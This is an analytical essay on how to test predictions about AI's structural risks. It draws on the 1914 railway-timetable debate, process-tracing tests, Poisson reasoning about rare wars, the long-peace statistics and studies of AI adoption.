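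The railway claim has the same parts as the nuclear one. The mechanism claim is that railways put countries that mobilised late at a disadvantage. The risk claim is that this made war more likely once a crisis had begun, and the outcome claim is that it caused the war of 1914. Zwetsloot and Dafoe used the case only to illustrate how a technology can do harm while working as intended, and acknowledged that historians still argue about how much the railways mattered.

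Van Evera (1984), in *The Cult of the Offensive*, gave a fuller version, in which the root cause was a mistaken belief among European soldiers and politicians that attackers had the advantage in war. Machine guns, barbed wire and railways had in fact strengthened defenders. The French general Ferdinand Foch tried to prove the attackers' advantage with arithmetic. If 2,000 men attack 1,000 and everybody fires once a minute, the attackers fire 1,000 more bullets a minute than the defenders. If everybody fires ten times a minute, they fire 10,000 more. Foch concluded that better guns help the attacker, but he ignored that the defenders are in trenches and the attackers are in the open.

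Anyone who believed this would also believe that a small lead could decide a war. Joseph Joffre, the head of the French army, told his government that France would lose ten to twelve miles of territory for each day it delayed calling up reservists. On 30 July his German counterpart, Helmuth von Moltke, urged Austria-Hungary to mobilise because "every hour of delay" made things worse. Van Evera concluded that the urge to move first helped cause the war. His evidence was that leaders thought a lead of one to three days mattered, thought they could briefly hide their preparations, and did hide some of them.

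### What the timetables leave out

In *New Light on 1914?*, Jervis, Trachtenberg and colleagues (2017) debated the causes of the First World War in an online forum for historians and political scientists. Trachtenberg examined the argument that Russia's general mobilisation on 30 July cut short negotiations that would normally have ended in agreement. He thought it largely correct but saw a problem with taking it too far, because military moves had also started the negotiations. Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, the German chancellor, had assumed Russia was bluffing. On 29 July he learned that Russia had mobilised part of its army against Austria-Hungary, and at three the next morning he demanded that Vienna accept a negotiated settlement.

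Without railways and rigid war plans in 1914, governments would have been under less pressure to fight quickly but also under less pressure to compromise. Trachtenberg also found it astonishing how little thought any government had given to the terms of a settlement, so the timetables may not have interrupted a deal that anyone was close to making.

Dale Copeland, another contributor, rejected the focus on timetables. He argued that Germany preferred a continental war to any settlement, because Russia was growing stronger and this might be the last good opportunity to fight. On that view, the order in which armies mobilised hardly matters. Stephen Schuker reached a similar conclusion through a different argument. Earlier, the German historian Fritz Fischer had argued that Germany would have gone to war anyway and welcomed Russia's mobilisation as a pretext.

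Van Evera's terms help to separate the two explanations. A state starts a pre-emptive war because whoever moves first gains an advantage, and a preventive war because it expects to be weaker later. But during the last week of July 1914, the two motives would have produced much the same behaviour. A general who feared what the Russian army would become by 1917 and one who feared what it could do within days would both have pressed the government to act at once. Bethmann Hollweg later said that it had been, in a certain sense, a preventive war, but Trachtenberg found similar thinking among French leaders, so even that admission does not show that Germany was the main cause.

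### Why the archives have not settled it

In his introduction to the forum, Jervis quoted the historian Bernadotte Schmitt, who in 1929 found it "somewhat melancholy" that four fair-minded men had used the same materials and failed to agree. Jervis was confident that historians would always disagree, apart from temporary periods of consensus. He thought this was partly because scholars have professional incentives to say something new. If so, whether historians agree doesn't show how good the evidence is.

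The history of the debate supports him. According to the online encyclopedia 1914-1918-Online, Fischer's view had become the new orthodoxy by the 1970s, and later work gradually weakened it. New documents often raised new questions instead of settling old ones. The collections published between the wars came from foreign ministries, so historians concentrated on diplomats and neglected soldiers and economic interests. After the fall of communism, papers on military planning returned to Germany, and historians began arguing again about the Schlieffen Plan.

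Some of the published record was also unreliable. The editors of the main German collection left out revealing notes the Kaiser had written in the margins, and the collection included falsified documents. Trachtenberg describes how historians wanted the official French collection to include a French report from 1913 in which a Serbian minister looked forward to war with Austria. Foreign ministry officials objected, and the foreign minister sided with them.

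Genuine documents can mislead too, because people give different reasons to different audiences. Vladimir Sukhomlinov, Russia's war minister, took a hard line in government meetings during the July crisis, but made sure through informal channels that the foreign minister knew how weak the army was. A historian who had only the minutes would misjudge what he believed. Van Evera conceded that nobody can determine the motives behind the mobilisations "with finality", so he has to infer them from circumstances and from people's earlier beliefs.

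### Hoop tests and smoking guns

Social scientists call this kind of work process tracing. BetterEvaluation's guide *Process Tracing* describes it as using clues within a case to decide between possible explanations. Collier (2011) complained in *Understanding Process Tracing* that scholars often invoke the method without understanding it well or applying it rigorously. The method's main tools are tests that differ in what a researcher learns from a pass or a failure.

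A hoop test is a test that a claim must pass to survive. For example, a murder suspect must have been in the city on the day of the murder. If she was abroad, she did not do it in person, but being in the city does little to show that she did it, because many other people were there too. A smoking-gun test strongly supports a claim that passes it, as when the suspect is found with a gun that has just been fired. BetterEvaluation notes that failing this test weakens a claim without eliminating it, since a guilty person may have thrown the gun away.

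According to an article in *Qualitative & Multi-Method Research* (2014), the tests draw informally on Bayesian logic, so the likelihood ratio shows why they behave differently. The table uses invented probabilities and starts from 50 percent confidence in the claim.

| | Hoop test | Smoking-gun test |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of finding the evidence if the claim is true | 95% | 20% |
| Chance of finding it if the claim is false | 60% | 2% |
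| Likelihood ratio if found | 1.6 | 10 |
| Likelihood ratio if missing | 0.13 | 0.82 |
| Confidence after finding it | 61% | 91% |
| Confidence after a fair search fails | 11% | 45% |

In practice the probabilities are judgements, and two researchers may classify the same document differently. A letter counts as a smoking gun only if it would be very surprising under every serious rival explanation, so a researcher has to know those explanations first.

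The railway claim passes one hoop test. If timetables mattered, leaders must have thought that a delay of even a few days mattered, and Joffre and Moltke plainly did. But generals tend to ask for haste in most crises, whatever the technology, so passing this test adds little support for the claim.

The railways must also have limited what governments could do, and there is good evidence that they did. Rauchensteiner's *The First World War*, a history of the Habsburg monarchy's part in the war, reports that the Austro-Hungarian railways could carry 153 trains a day to the deployment zones facing Russia, while Russia could run 260 or more. It also describes how planners had repeatedly promised that they could redirect one section of the army, the B Echelon, without trouble until the fifth day of mobilisation. When the moment came, Vienna learned that mobilisation against Russia could not begin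 before 4 August. The timetable was a real constraint in this case, but it held a government back.

If the timetables had dictated decisions, as Taylor's word "imposed" implies, politicians should have been unable to trade military time for political advantage, yet they did so on both sides. President Poincaré kept French troops ten kilometres behind the frontier so that no accidental clash could make France look like the aggressor. German civilian leaders preferred to let Russia order general mobilisation first, so that Germans would see the war as defensive, and they accepted some military disadvantage. By 1 August, according to a report in Van Evera's article, the Prussian war ministry was "very indignant" about the lost day. This evidence contradicts the strong version of the claim but is consistent with the weaker version, that timetables added pressure.

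A smoking gun would be a document in which a leader who wanted to stop gave the schedule as the reason he could not. Bethmann Hollweg's demand to Vienna comes close, since he tried to back away and Russia's general mobilisation overtook him within a day. But the demand is weaker evidence than it seems, because Russia's earlier partial mobilisation had prompted him to make it.

The tests therefore support the modest claim that war plans built around railways made leaders think that days mattered and left little time to bargain. They do not establish the claim about the outcome, because the documents record what people thought and did, and nobody in 1914 knew what would have happened without the railways. An inaccurate claim can still be useful. The National Interest's *The Great War* calls the timetable interpretation in Barbara Tuchman's *The Guns of August* mistaken but of considerable value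 during the Cuban missile crisis.

### The traces a frightened nuclear state would leave

Zwetsloot and Dafoe's nuclear prediction also depends on a frightened state deciding to move first. The fighting "might not directly involve AI systems at all", as they put it, but the earlier steps should leave evidence.

| Step | Trace | Another possible cause |
|---|---|---|
| One state can find weapons it used to miss | Targeting plans that now include mobile launchers or submarines on patrol | More satellites and sensors, with ordinary software |
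| Its rival believes this | Secret assessments that its forces are easier to find | Rumour, or a navy asking for money |
| The rival changes its force posture | More decoys, more frequent moves, higher alert | Faster missiles, or the end of treaty limits |
| The rival changes its doctrine | Plans to launch on warning, or authority for commanders to fire if cut off | Fear of an attack on its leaders |
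| It escalates early in a crisis | Minutes in which officials give vulnerability as the reason | A decision to fight for other reasons |

The order of events provides a hoop test. If AI tracking caused a change in posture, the frightened state's officials must have worried about tracking before making the change. If they began to worry only afterwards, or if their assessments at the time rated the forces as safe from tracking, the claim fails for that state. The final step, from fear to escalation, has a separate test. If officials in a crisis never discussed the danger of losing their weapons, fear of AI tracking did not make them escalate, even if the tracking worked perfectly.

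A smoking gun is evidence that other causes would rarely produce. One example would be an order to change the sounds a submarine makes in ways designed to confuse software trained on recordings of it, with a memo that gives this reason. A secret decision paper that named AI tracking as the main reason for a higher alert level would also be strong evidence, especially if it was written before the government needed a public justification. Buying more decoys would not qualify, since navies have many reasons to buy them.

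Van Evera's analysis of 1914 helps show when this kind of fear would push a state to move first. He held that the incentive depends on whether a state can act in secret, how much a secret move would change the balance of forces, and how much territory that change would let it conquer or defend. In a nuclear crisis, the last factor becomes what the other side could still do after a first strike. A state that could destroy nine of its rival's ten missile submarines would gain little by striking if the tenth could still destroy the attacker's cities. The rival, knowing this, would have less reason to panic. AI could therefore greatly improve submarine tracking without creating much pressure to escalate.

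The submarine research described earlier bears on the mechanism claim in the first row of the table. If Sanchez and Stefanick are right to doubt the threat, the prediction may fail its first hoop test for submarines, at least in the version where the tracking works. The version in which governments only believe that it works would survive. 1914 shows that this is a serious possibility, because railways helped defenders and the generals planned to attack anyway.

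Pimpale's argument about a large lead in AI also mainly concerns capability. Evidence for the risk claim would have to come from the threatened side's patrols, alerts and war plans. A result about submarines also can't settle the matter for missiles on trucks. Crews on land hide from satellites and aircraft rather than underwater microphones, and a programme that is poor at detecting quiet submarines might be good at spotting trucks in photographs. Analysts should score the two predictions separately.

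### Secrecy and other causes

Most of these traces would be secret. A navy that can follow a rival's submarines has a strong reason to hide it, because the rival would change its habits if it knew. A government whose submarines are exposed has reason to deny it, since admitting it could invite an attack. Its navy may exaggerate the danger when asking for a bigger budget. Officials' stated reasons are therefore biased in both directions, and Sukhomlinov's example suggests that the same official may mislead one audience and be frank with another.

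The Russian, German and Austro-Hungarian governments of 1914 had all fallen by the end of 1918, and between the wars historians and officials published large collections of their diplomatic papers. The Bolsheviks wanted to discredit the tsar and the other great powers, so they had no reason to hold back incriminating documents. A nuclear state that survives a crisis would have no such motive, so historians might wait much longer for its records.

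Secrecy makes some tests harder to run than others. If no one can look at a state's assessments, the claim has neither passed nor failed that hoop test, and the analyst's confidence should not change. This protects the prediction from unfair rejection, but it also lets people defend it indefinitely by saying that the evidence is secret. Satellites can photograph more visible changes, such as submarines in port, launchers outside their garrisons and new missile silos. These images could contradict a forecast that a frightened state will disperse its weapons, but they can't show why weapons moved.

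Hypersonic missiles are a serious rival cause. They are fast and can manoeuvre in flight, which may leave less time to respond to a warning. Like any missile, they are most useful against targets whose location the attacker already knows, such as silos, airfields and command centres. A state that feared them would therefore have good reason to rely more on submarines, while one that feared AI tracking at sea would have reason to rely less on submarines. If a nuclear power moved warheads from submarines to land while its rivals were deploying hypersonic missiles, that would be better evidence of worry about tracking than a general rise in alert levels, which both causes would produce.

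The two causes are harder to separate for mobile launchers because they work together. Hitting a launcher takes both a recent position and a weapon that can arrive before it drives away, so quick analysis of satellite images and a fast missile may each be of little use without the other. If a state then disperses its launchers, there may be no single answer to how much of the change AI caused, just as there may be none for a trainee who lost a job to remote work and AI together.

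New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026. Both countries now have more freedom to add warheads regardless of what AI can do, so a larger arsenal in 2030 would be weak evidence for the AI prediction. Changes that came well before 2026 are easier to separate from the treaty's end, although planners who saw it coming may have prepared early. The treaty also provided for inspections and regular exchanges of data on launchers, and without them analysts have fewer records to help them tell one cause from another.

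## Why a few years of data say little

Researchers who have only one case to study can at least wait for more evidence from it. In the seven years since Zwetsloot and Dafoe published their article, no two great powers have gone to war, and total employment in American payroll records has grown. A sceptic might reasonably ask how much longer to wait before dropping the predictions.

A few years without a predicted harm can be weak evidence against the prediction, either because the harm is rare or because it is slow to appear. Wars between great powers are so rare that several years without one are likely whatever effect AI has had on the risk. Changes in how firms work are much more common, but they can take decades to show up in statistics, so even someone who believes the prediction would expect to see little at first.

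### The arithmetic of rare events

The analyst in the submarine example learned almost nothing from one peaceful year. More peaceful years add up slowly, and the Poisson distribution gives the pace. It describes events that occur independently at a steady average rate of λ (lambda) per year. The probability of exactly k events in T years is

P(k) = (λT)^k × e^(−λT) / k!

Here e is about 2.718, and k! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to k. If no events occur, k is 0 and the formula simplifies to e^(−λT).

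Suppose, with invented rates, that the yearly chance of a great-power war is 1 percent without AI and that AI may have doubled it to 2 percent. The probability of seven years without such a war is then 93.2 percent (e^(−0.07)) if AI has not doubled the rate and 86.9 percent (e^(−0.14)) if it has. The likelihood ratio is 93.2/86.9, or about 1.07, against the doubling, so someone who gave the doubling a 50 percent chance in 2019 should now give it 48 percent.

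For the ratio to reach 10, which would be fairly strong evidence, the quiet would have to last about 230 years:

T = ln(10) / (0.02 − 0.01) ≈ 230

Even if AI had changed nothing, peace would probably not last 230 years. With a 1 percent yearly chance of war, the chance of going that long without one is only one in ten.

A war would be more informative than a quiet year, but not decisive. Exactly one war in the seven years has a probability of 6.5 percent without the doubling and 12.2 percent with it. That ratio of about 1.9 would raise the same person's confidence in the doubling from 50 to 65 percent. Each war by itself doubles the odds that the rate has doubled, which cancels the evidence from 69 quiet years. If the true rate stayed at 1 percent, chance wars would keep offsetting the evidence from quiet years, and the analyst would need about 750 years on average to reach a ratio of 10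 against the doubling.

Her task would be harder in practice than in this example, which assumes that she knows the rate without AI. She would have to estimate it from past wars, and researchers disagree about what the record of those wars implies.

### Has war become rarer since 1945?

Scholars call the relative lack of major wars between states since 1945 the long peace. They disagree about whether it reflects a real change, and their dispute resembles the one over AI, except that they have far more data.

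*Trends and fluctuations in the severity of interstate wars* (Clauset, 2018) compares Lewis Fry Richardson's model of war with data on 95 wars between 1823 and 2003, each with at least 1,000 battle deaths. In Richardson's model, wars begin at a constant average rate, which Clauset estimated at one every 1.91 years. Their sizes follow a power law, in which the probability of a war that kills x people is proportional to x^(−α). Clauset estimated α at 1.53 for wars with more than about 7,000 battle deaths.

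Power laws with an α that low produce long runs of small events and, rarely, an enormous one. *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (Clauset, 2019), a follow-up chapter, illustrates this with people's heights. If the heights of Americans followed a power law with the same average as now, 180 million of them would be 17 centimetres tall and one would be as tall as the Empire State Building. Anyone walking along a line of these people would pass one tiny person after another and could easily think that people were getting shorter.

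Clauset called a war large if it was in the top quarter by size, which meant at least 26,625 battle deaths.

| Period | Large wars | Average gap between them |
|---|---|---|
| 1823–1939 | 19 | 6.2 years |
| 1914–1939 only | 10 | 2.7 years |
| 1940–2003 | 5 | 12.8 years |

To see whether the drop after 1939 was unusual, Clauset simulated many alternative histories. Each kept the real starting years of the 95 wars but gave every war a size drawn at random from the historical list, so nothing changed in 1945 in these simulated histories. About 62 percent of them contained a stretch of 64 years with five or fewer large wars, and about 11 percent had a stretch as violent as 1914–1939. According to the University of Colorado Boulder's *Nothing unusual about 'the long peace' since WWII* (2018), Clauset wrote that the post-war pattern would have to continue for at least another 100 to 140 years to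 become a statistically significant trend. According to the follow-up chapter, it would reach significance only a few decades sooner even if no large war had occurred after 2003.

By 2003, nuclear weapons, the United Nations and NATO had been created, and democracy had spread. Clauset didn't rule out that these developments had made war less likely, but he concluded that any change cannot have been dramatic, and that nobody could yet tell from the counts whether peace efforts were working. If six decades of war counts were not enough to detect the combined effect of these developments, seven years will not be enough to detect a much subtler effect of AI.

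Clauset's result partly reflects how he framed the test. A long peace is more likely to occur somewhere in 181 years than to start in a year named beforehand. A strategist who thought in 1945 that the atomic bomb would prevent large wars had a reason to start counting in that year, and fewer than 62 percent of the simulated histories would have matched her prediction. Clauset also conceded that the long wait is probably due in part to the small sample of 95 wars.

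### Clauset's critics

Nygård, Hjort and Cunen (2020), in *Statistical sightings of better angels*, reached a different conclusion from the same database. They looked for a change-point, a year after which the sizes of wars seem to come from a different distribution. They modelled wars of every size, whereas earlier work had concentrated on the largest, and found the series less stable than earlier researchers had thought. The most likely year for a change was 1950. Fagan, Knight and colleagues (2019), in *Changepoint analysis of historical battle deaths*, also found a change around 1950, as well as changes in the 1830s, around 1910 and in 1994.

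Both sides could be right. If the typical war has become smaller but the chance of a gigantic one hasn't changed, a method that uses every war will find a change, while one that concentrates on the largest wars will not. The nuclear prediction depends on the chance of a gigantic war, and there is the least data on wars of that size.

In *Decline of war or end of positive check?*, van Weezel (2020) noted that the idea of a long peace can be criticized as Eurocentric. Clauset suggested that wars may have become rarer in Europe and more common in Africa, the Middle East and Southeast Asia, leaving the world total almost unchanged. A single global count would hide both changes.

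The critics' success offers little hope of a quick result about AI, because they had more than half a century of wars after their change-point and still could not date it closely. According to *The Long Peace Most Likely Began during the Vietnam War*, from the Peace Research Institute Oslo, an earlier analysis by the same group had pointed to 1965. Hjort told Apollon, the University of Oslo's research magazine, that the Korean War was the best guess but that 1945 or the end of the Vietnam War was also possible, a range of 30 years. Clauset, Walter and colleagues (2025), in *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars*, still describe claims of a lasting post-war trend as controversial.

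### What shortens the wait

Clauset's estimate of 100 to 140 years assumes that researchers use only wars' start dates and death tolls. In the Nautilus interview *Here's Why Our Postwar “Long Peace” Is Fragile*, he said that a model that included where wars were fought, by whom and why could reduce the number somewhat.

Researchers can also get more data by studying how fighting changes within each war. Clauset and colleagues (2025) used yearly battle deaths from 1946 to 2008 to calculate how much the fighting grew or shrank each year. Only 22 wars between states or involving outside territories met their criteria, but those that lasted more than a year supplied 97 yearly changes, and civil wars supplied another 1,415. The changes in the two groups looked statistically alike, so researchers may be able to learn something about escalation between states from civil wars. If AI made wars escalate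 faster, the distribution of these changes should shift upwards, and a researcher might notice that long before any effect showed in the number of wars.

The gain is smaller than the counts suggest. In 44 percent of the civil-war cases the number of deaths did not change, probably because the database often divides the total for several years evenly among them. Yearly figures are also too coarse for the flash wars that worry Dafoe, because one that began and ended in an afternoon would appear as a single number.

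Disputes that stop short of war are more common than wars. Conflict researchers use the term *militarized interstate disputes* for any threat, display or use of force by a government against another state. *Testing the power-law hypothesis of the interconflict interval* covers both these disputes and wars. If the frightened states in Zwetsloot and Dafoe's prediction escalate earlier, more disputes should turn into wars, or at least into shooting. But disputes and wars don't always rise together. Clauset noted that military disputes seem to have been increasing while the rate of wars looked stable, so anyone using disputes as a stand-in for wars would have raised a false alarm.

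*Combining Information Across Diverse Sources* (Cunen and Hjort, 2020) presents a general method for using indirect evidence of this kind. One example combines eleven trials of drugs meant to reduce bleeding after childbirth. Six trials reported average blood loss. The other five reported only how many women lost more than 500 millilitres, which is not enough to calculate the effect in millilitres. The method can still use those five, because a model of how blood loss varies between patients connects the two kinds of report. Together, the eleven trials gave an estimated reduction of about 84 millilitres, which was more precise than the estimate from any of the six alone. The paper also applies the method to the long peace, combining "hard" data with noisier "soft" data.

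For AI and war, there is no model that connects data on military alerts to the risk of war. Nobody knows how many extra alerts correspond to one extra percentage point of yearly war risk, or whether the number is the same for Russia as for India. Without such a model, more data can improve estimates of how often alerts happen while leaving the risk of war as uncertain as before.

### Why general-purpose technologies show up late

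Millions of people start and leave jobs every month, so researchers studying labour displacement don't have to wait for a rare event. But a new technology takes time to affect employment after it arrives.

In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that one could see the computer age "everywhere but in the productivity statistics". David (1990), in *The Dynamo and the Computer*, answered this puzzle with the history of the dynamo, the machine that generates electric power. Electric light bulbs were available by 1879, and New York and London had generating stations by 1881. Yet according to an article on the History News Network, a thoughtful observer in 1900 would have found little evidence that electricity was making business more efficient. In the United States, electric lighting and motors reached half of their potential use only in the 1920s. During that decade, productivity growth sped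 up in 13 of the 14 major branches of American manufacturing.

The gains from electric motors were delayed because factories had been built for steam power. A steam-powered factory had one huge engine, with drive belts that ran every machine at the same speed, so owners stacked the machines on several floors around it. An owner who replaced only the engine with a big electric motor gained little. The larger gains came when each machine had its own motor and owners could arrange the machines in the order of the work, which usually required a new building. *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT* quotes David's explanation that it was unprofitable to replace steam and water-powered plants that still worked.

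National accounts add to the delay because they measure intangible investment poorly. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2021) point out in *The Productivity J-Curve* that general-purpose technologies need a lot of complementary investment, much of it intangible, such as training staff and redesigning how they work.

If a firm with 100 staff who make 100 units a year assigns 10 of them to reorganise its work around AI, output falls to 90. Official productivity falls by 10 percent, even though the reorganisation is a valuable investment. If the firm makes 120 units with the same staff a few years later, the whole gain counts as productivity growth, although part of it is the return on the earlier, unrecorded investment. On a graph, measured productivity dips and then climbs in a J shape. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson estimated that, adjusted for intangible investments related to computers,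 US productivity at the end of 2017 was 15.9 percent above the official level.

The dip could also mislead someone testing the displacement prediction. In the invented firm, AI at first seems to require more people for each unit of output. If customers want no more than 100 units, the firm later needs only about 83 people to make them, but those jobs disappear only after the reorganisation. An analyst who stopped at the bottom of the J would have recorded the opposite of the long-run effect. Monopoly could be delayed in the same way if a company needs several years to use its AI systems to cut costs below what its rivals can match.

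People can also cite lags to excuse a prediction that has not come true. Historians study the dynamo because it eventually mattered, but a technology that never came to matter could have looked the same in its first 20 years. The dynamo's history is therefore not evidence for a structural prediction.

### Which year to start from

How much a quiet period counts as evidence depends on when it began. Arguments about AI commonly use one of three starting dates. A sceptic may count from 2019, when Zwetsloot and Dafoe published, or from the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. A believer may prefer the date when firms began to use AI seriously, which is much harder to determine. In the Census Bureau's survey, 10 percent of American businesses were using AI in production by September 2025, up from under 5 percent at the start of 2024.

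A simple model of delay shows how much the choice matters. Suppose someone thinks that AI will either have a certain visible effect on jobs within 20 years of the starting date, with every year equally likely, or never have it. After t years of silence, the likelihood ratio for the claim is (20 − t)/20. Someone who started at 50 percent confidence would now be here:

| Starting date | Quiet years by October 2026 | Likelihood ratio | Confidence now |
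|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 article | about 7 | 0.65 | 39% |
| ChatGPT's release | about 4 | 0.80 | 44% |
| A tenth of firms using AI | about 1 | 0.95 | 49% |

The right starting date is when the cause in the prediction began to operate, regardless of which row suits one's side. The five predictions of 2019 don't share a starting date. For office jobs, the relevant cause is employers' use of AI. The release of ChatGPT is a reasonable earliest date for claims about chatbots, but it has no bearing on submarine tracking. The starting date there is when a navy deploys a better system, and outsiders may not learn that date for decades.

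A threshold such as a tenth of firms is also crude, because adoption is gradual. Epidemiologists handle a similar problem by counting person-years of exposure to a chemical instead of years since it went on sale. The same can be done, very roughly, for firms. If adoption rose in a straight line between the survey's figures, and if the old question would have given about 11 percent in May 2026, then American businesses had used AI in production for an average of about ten weeks each between the start of 2024 and that month. Large firms adopt earlier and employ more people, so the average worker's employer has used it for longer. Even so, this is a short time to look for an effect that depends on reorganising a whole firm.

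A trend can also mislead if its starting date falls at an extreme. Wars after 1945 look few partly because the decades before were unusually violent, so some of the decline may be a return to normal.

### Why the window may close sooner for AI

The dynamo may be a poor guide to AI. A factory owner had to put up a new building, while an office worker can open a chatbot on a computer she already has. Electricity took about 40 years from the first generating stations to reach half of its potential use in American factories. By May 2026, less than four years after ChatGPT's release, about a fifth of American firms reported using AI in some part of their business. AI products are also improving much faster than the steam engine's rivals did while firms were learning to use them.

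If delays are shorter, years without the predicted harm are stronger evidence against the prediction. In the model above, replacing 20 years with 10 lowers the likelihood ratio after four such years from 0.8 to 0.6, and confidence falls to 38 percent instead of 44. Someone who argues that AI will transform work faster than any earlier technology therefore can't also explain the absence of harm so far by noting that electricity took 40 years.

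Firms can adopt AI quickly without reorganising quickly. A firm that uses AI only for marketing copy counts as an adopter, just like one that has rebuilt its production around AI. Electric lighting spread in a similar way through factories that still drove their machines with belts. Rapid improvement in AI may bring the effects forward, but it also makes older results less informative, because a study can't show the effects of systems that did not yet exist.

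### When silence does become evidence

Years without the predicted event are evidence against a claim to the extent that they would be unlikely if the claim were true. In the war example, how unlikely they would be depends on the size of the claimed increase in risk. The table again uses the invented 1 percent yearly risk of war without AI.

| Claimed yearly rate with AI | Ratio against the claim after 7 quiet years | Quiet years needed for a ratio of 10 |
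|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.07 | 230 |
| 5% | 1.3 | 58 |
| 10% | 1.9 | 26 |
| 50% (one war every two years) | 31 | 5 |

Seven years without a great-power war are strong evidence against a 2019 prediction that AI would soon make such wars routine, but almost no evidence against the claim that AI has doubled a small risk of one. That doubling would still matter enormously. If a nuclear war would kill billions, raising the annual risk from 1% to 2% would add hundreds of millions of deaths in expectation over a century.

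Each year without a predicted rare event is equally strong evidence against the prediction, however long the record. For a slow effect with a time limit, each year without the effect is stronger evidence than the year before, because less time remains for it to appear. If the limit is 20 years and confidence starts at 50 percent, it falls to 49 percent after one year without the effect and to 9 percent after 18, and the twentieth such year refutes the claim. If the claim has no time limit, such as that AI will displace workers "eventually", no single year without the effect makes much difference.

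As of October 2026, payroll records are strong evidence against the version of the displacement claim that predicted mass unemployment by the middle of this year. They are much weaker evidence against a slow decline in office work over the 2030s. They are not yet evidence for or against the prediction by Kulveit and colleagues, which concerns what happens after machines can do nearly all cognitive work.

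Failing to find an effect is also informative only if the measurement was precise enough to detect it. The household survey of young workers, for example, would probably miss a real effect of one point. Its null result is evidence against a 20-point gap across the whole economy but almost none against a one-point gap.

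## Evidence that would count, and tests stated in advance

A longer record helps only if researchers can separate AI's effect from other changes over the same years. The occupation scores used in most American job studies don't show which employers adopted AI, or when. Studies are more convincing when they use events that give some people AI earlier than others, or take it away, for reasons unrelated to the outcome. Such events are rare in military affairs, so for military predictions it is more useful to agree now on what evidence would count for or against them.

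### Comparing firms that adopt at different times

Suppose firm A starts using an AI system in 2025 and firm B, a similar company, follows in 2027. Until 2027, B can be used to estimate what A would have done without AI. B is a better comparison than a firm that never adopts, because both A and B eventually found AI worth buying. But A is a poor comparison for B after 2027, since AI may still be changing A. If AI makes each firm's trainee intake fall by five people every year, both intakes fall by five in 2027, and the comparison wrongly shows no effect on B. Economists therefore compare each adopter only with firms that haven't adopted yet.

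Brynjolfsson and colleagues call comparisons of firms that adopt AI with firms that don't promising, but list four problems with them, citing work by Chandar and Klein Teeselink. One is that firms choose whether to adopt. Growing firms have money to spend on AI and would be hiring anyway, so AI can look as if it creates jobs. Struggling firms may buy AI to cut costs, which can make it look as if AI destroys jobs.

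Poor measurement also distorts the comparison, usually by making the effect look smaller. Suppose AI reduces junior hiring by 10 percent at firms where staff use it. If 20 percent of the firms recorded as adopters hardly use it, and staff at 30 percent of the recorded non-adopters use it without telling anyone, the measured gap is (0.8 − 0.3) × 10 = 5 percent, half the true effect.

Anticipation is harder to spot, because a firm that expects to buy AI next year may recruit fewer trainees this year. If it normally recruits 100, takes 90 in the year before adoption and 88 in the year after, a before-and-after comparison shows a loss of 2 when the true loss is 12. A careful researcher may also see hiring fall before adoption and conclude that something other than AI caused the drop.

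Economy-wide effects are the most serious of the four problems for structural predictions, because these predictions concern whole markets. For example, two firms might each have 100 staff. One adopts AI, wins customers from the other and grows to 110, while its rival shrinks to 80. Comparing the two suggests that AI adds 30 jobs, although their total staff has fallen by 10. Researchers can compare whole regions or industries instead, but there are fewer of these and they are less alike.

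The best evidence on adoption so far is a Danish study that found little effect of AI on earnings or hours. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, report that most employers in exposed occupations had launched chatbot initiatives and that workers said they benefited. Their estimates ruled out effects larger than 2 percent after two years. The result held for early-career jobs too. This is strong evidence against a large early effect at the workplaces that adopted chatbots. It is weaker evidence about the fourth problem, because a fall in hiring that affected every Danish employer equally would not show up in the comparison.

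### Lotteries, bans and outages

Choosing adopters at random solves the problem of self-selection, although nobody can do this with nuclear powers. An AI company with more applicants than places in a trial could draw lots, and researchers could then compare the winners with the losers over time. They could also detect some economy-wide effects by using the lottery to offer AI to nearly every firm in some towns and to only a few in others. If firms without AI do worse in the towns where most of their competitors have it, part of the adopters' gain was taken from those competitors.

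Bans and outages can test reliance on AI by taking it away. In spring 2023, Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT for about four weeks over privacy concerns. Outages at AI providers cut off access for a few hours, at times unrelated to their customers' hiring plans. If programmers' output drops during an outage, they were relying on the tool.

These interruptions are too short to test most structural predictions, because employers don't hire trainees in response to an afternoon without a chatbot. They can support the mechanism claim that AI now does part of a job, but not the claim that AI has reduced the number of jobs. A ban lasting years would be more informative, but a government willing to impose one would probably differ from its neighbours in other ways, and some of its citizens would evade it.

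### Facial recognition and protest in China

An instrument is something that changes the suspected cause and can affect the outcome only through that cause. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) used the weather as an instrument to study facial recognition and protest in China. The study bears on the cluster of extreme risks that Dafoe called inequality, turbulence and authoritarianism. But a police force that buys AI to prevent protests is using it deliberately, so some definitions would classify the harm as misuse.

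The study uses 9,267 reports of protests, demands and threats from 2014 to 2020, taken from a database of world news, and nearly 3 million government contracts from 2013 to 2019. In 28,023 of those contracts, police and other security agencies bought from companies that make facial-recognition AI. The study covers 344 prefectures, the administrative areas below the province, quarter by quarter.

Comparing prefectures with more and less AI would be misleading, because police buy AI where there has been unrest. When unrest in a prefecture rose by one standard deviation, a measure of typical variation, security agencies signed 0.20 standard deviations more AI contracts in the next quarter. But a booming city might have both more protests and more money for police, so the economists isolated the part of the unrest that came from the weather. They combined 18 weather measures, such as thunder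 and visibility, with whether unrest was happening elsewhere in China that day. An algorithm then kept the combinations that best predicted local unrest.

Using the weather raised the estimate to between 0.35 and 0.38. However, the method divides the data at random, and the median estimate over 100 random divisions was 0.24. The larger figures are therefore partly due to chance, though the median still agrees with the simple comparison's finding that police respond to unrest by buying AI.

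Beraja and colleagues say they cannot directly estimate whether the purchases worked. Instead, they tested whether weather that usually brings people onto the streets had less effect where police already owned more AI. In a prefecture with an average amount of police AI, weather one standard deviation more favourable to unrest raised unrest by 0.92 standard deviations. With one standard deviation more AI, the rise was 0.69, about a quarter smaller. The weather's effect fell by at least half where police had also bought surveillance cameras, but cameras without AI made no clear difference.

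They also ran a placebo test, which repeats the analysis with something that should have no effect, in this case AI bought by public banks, hospitals and schools. If well-run prefectures simply had both more technology and calmer streets, this AI should also seem to prevent protest. It reduced the weather's effect by only 0.04, which is indistinguishable from zero. But the police figure of 0.23 is uncertain too. If the two estimates are independent, the gap between them is only about 1.5 times its standard error, the amount it would typically vary by chance, so the contrast is less decisive than it looks.

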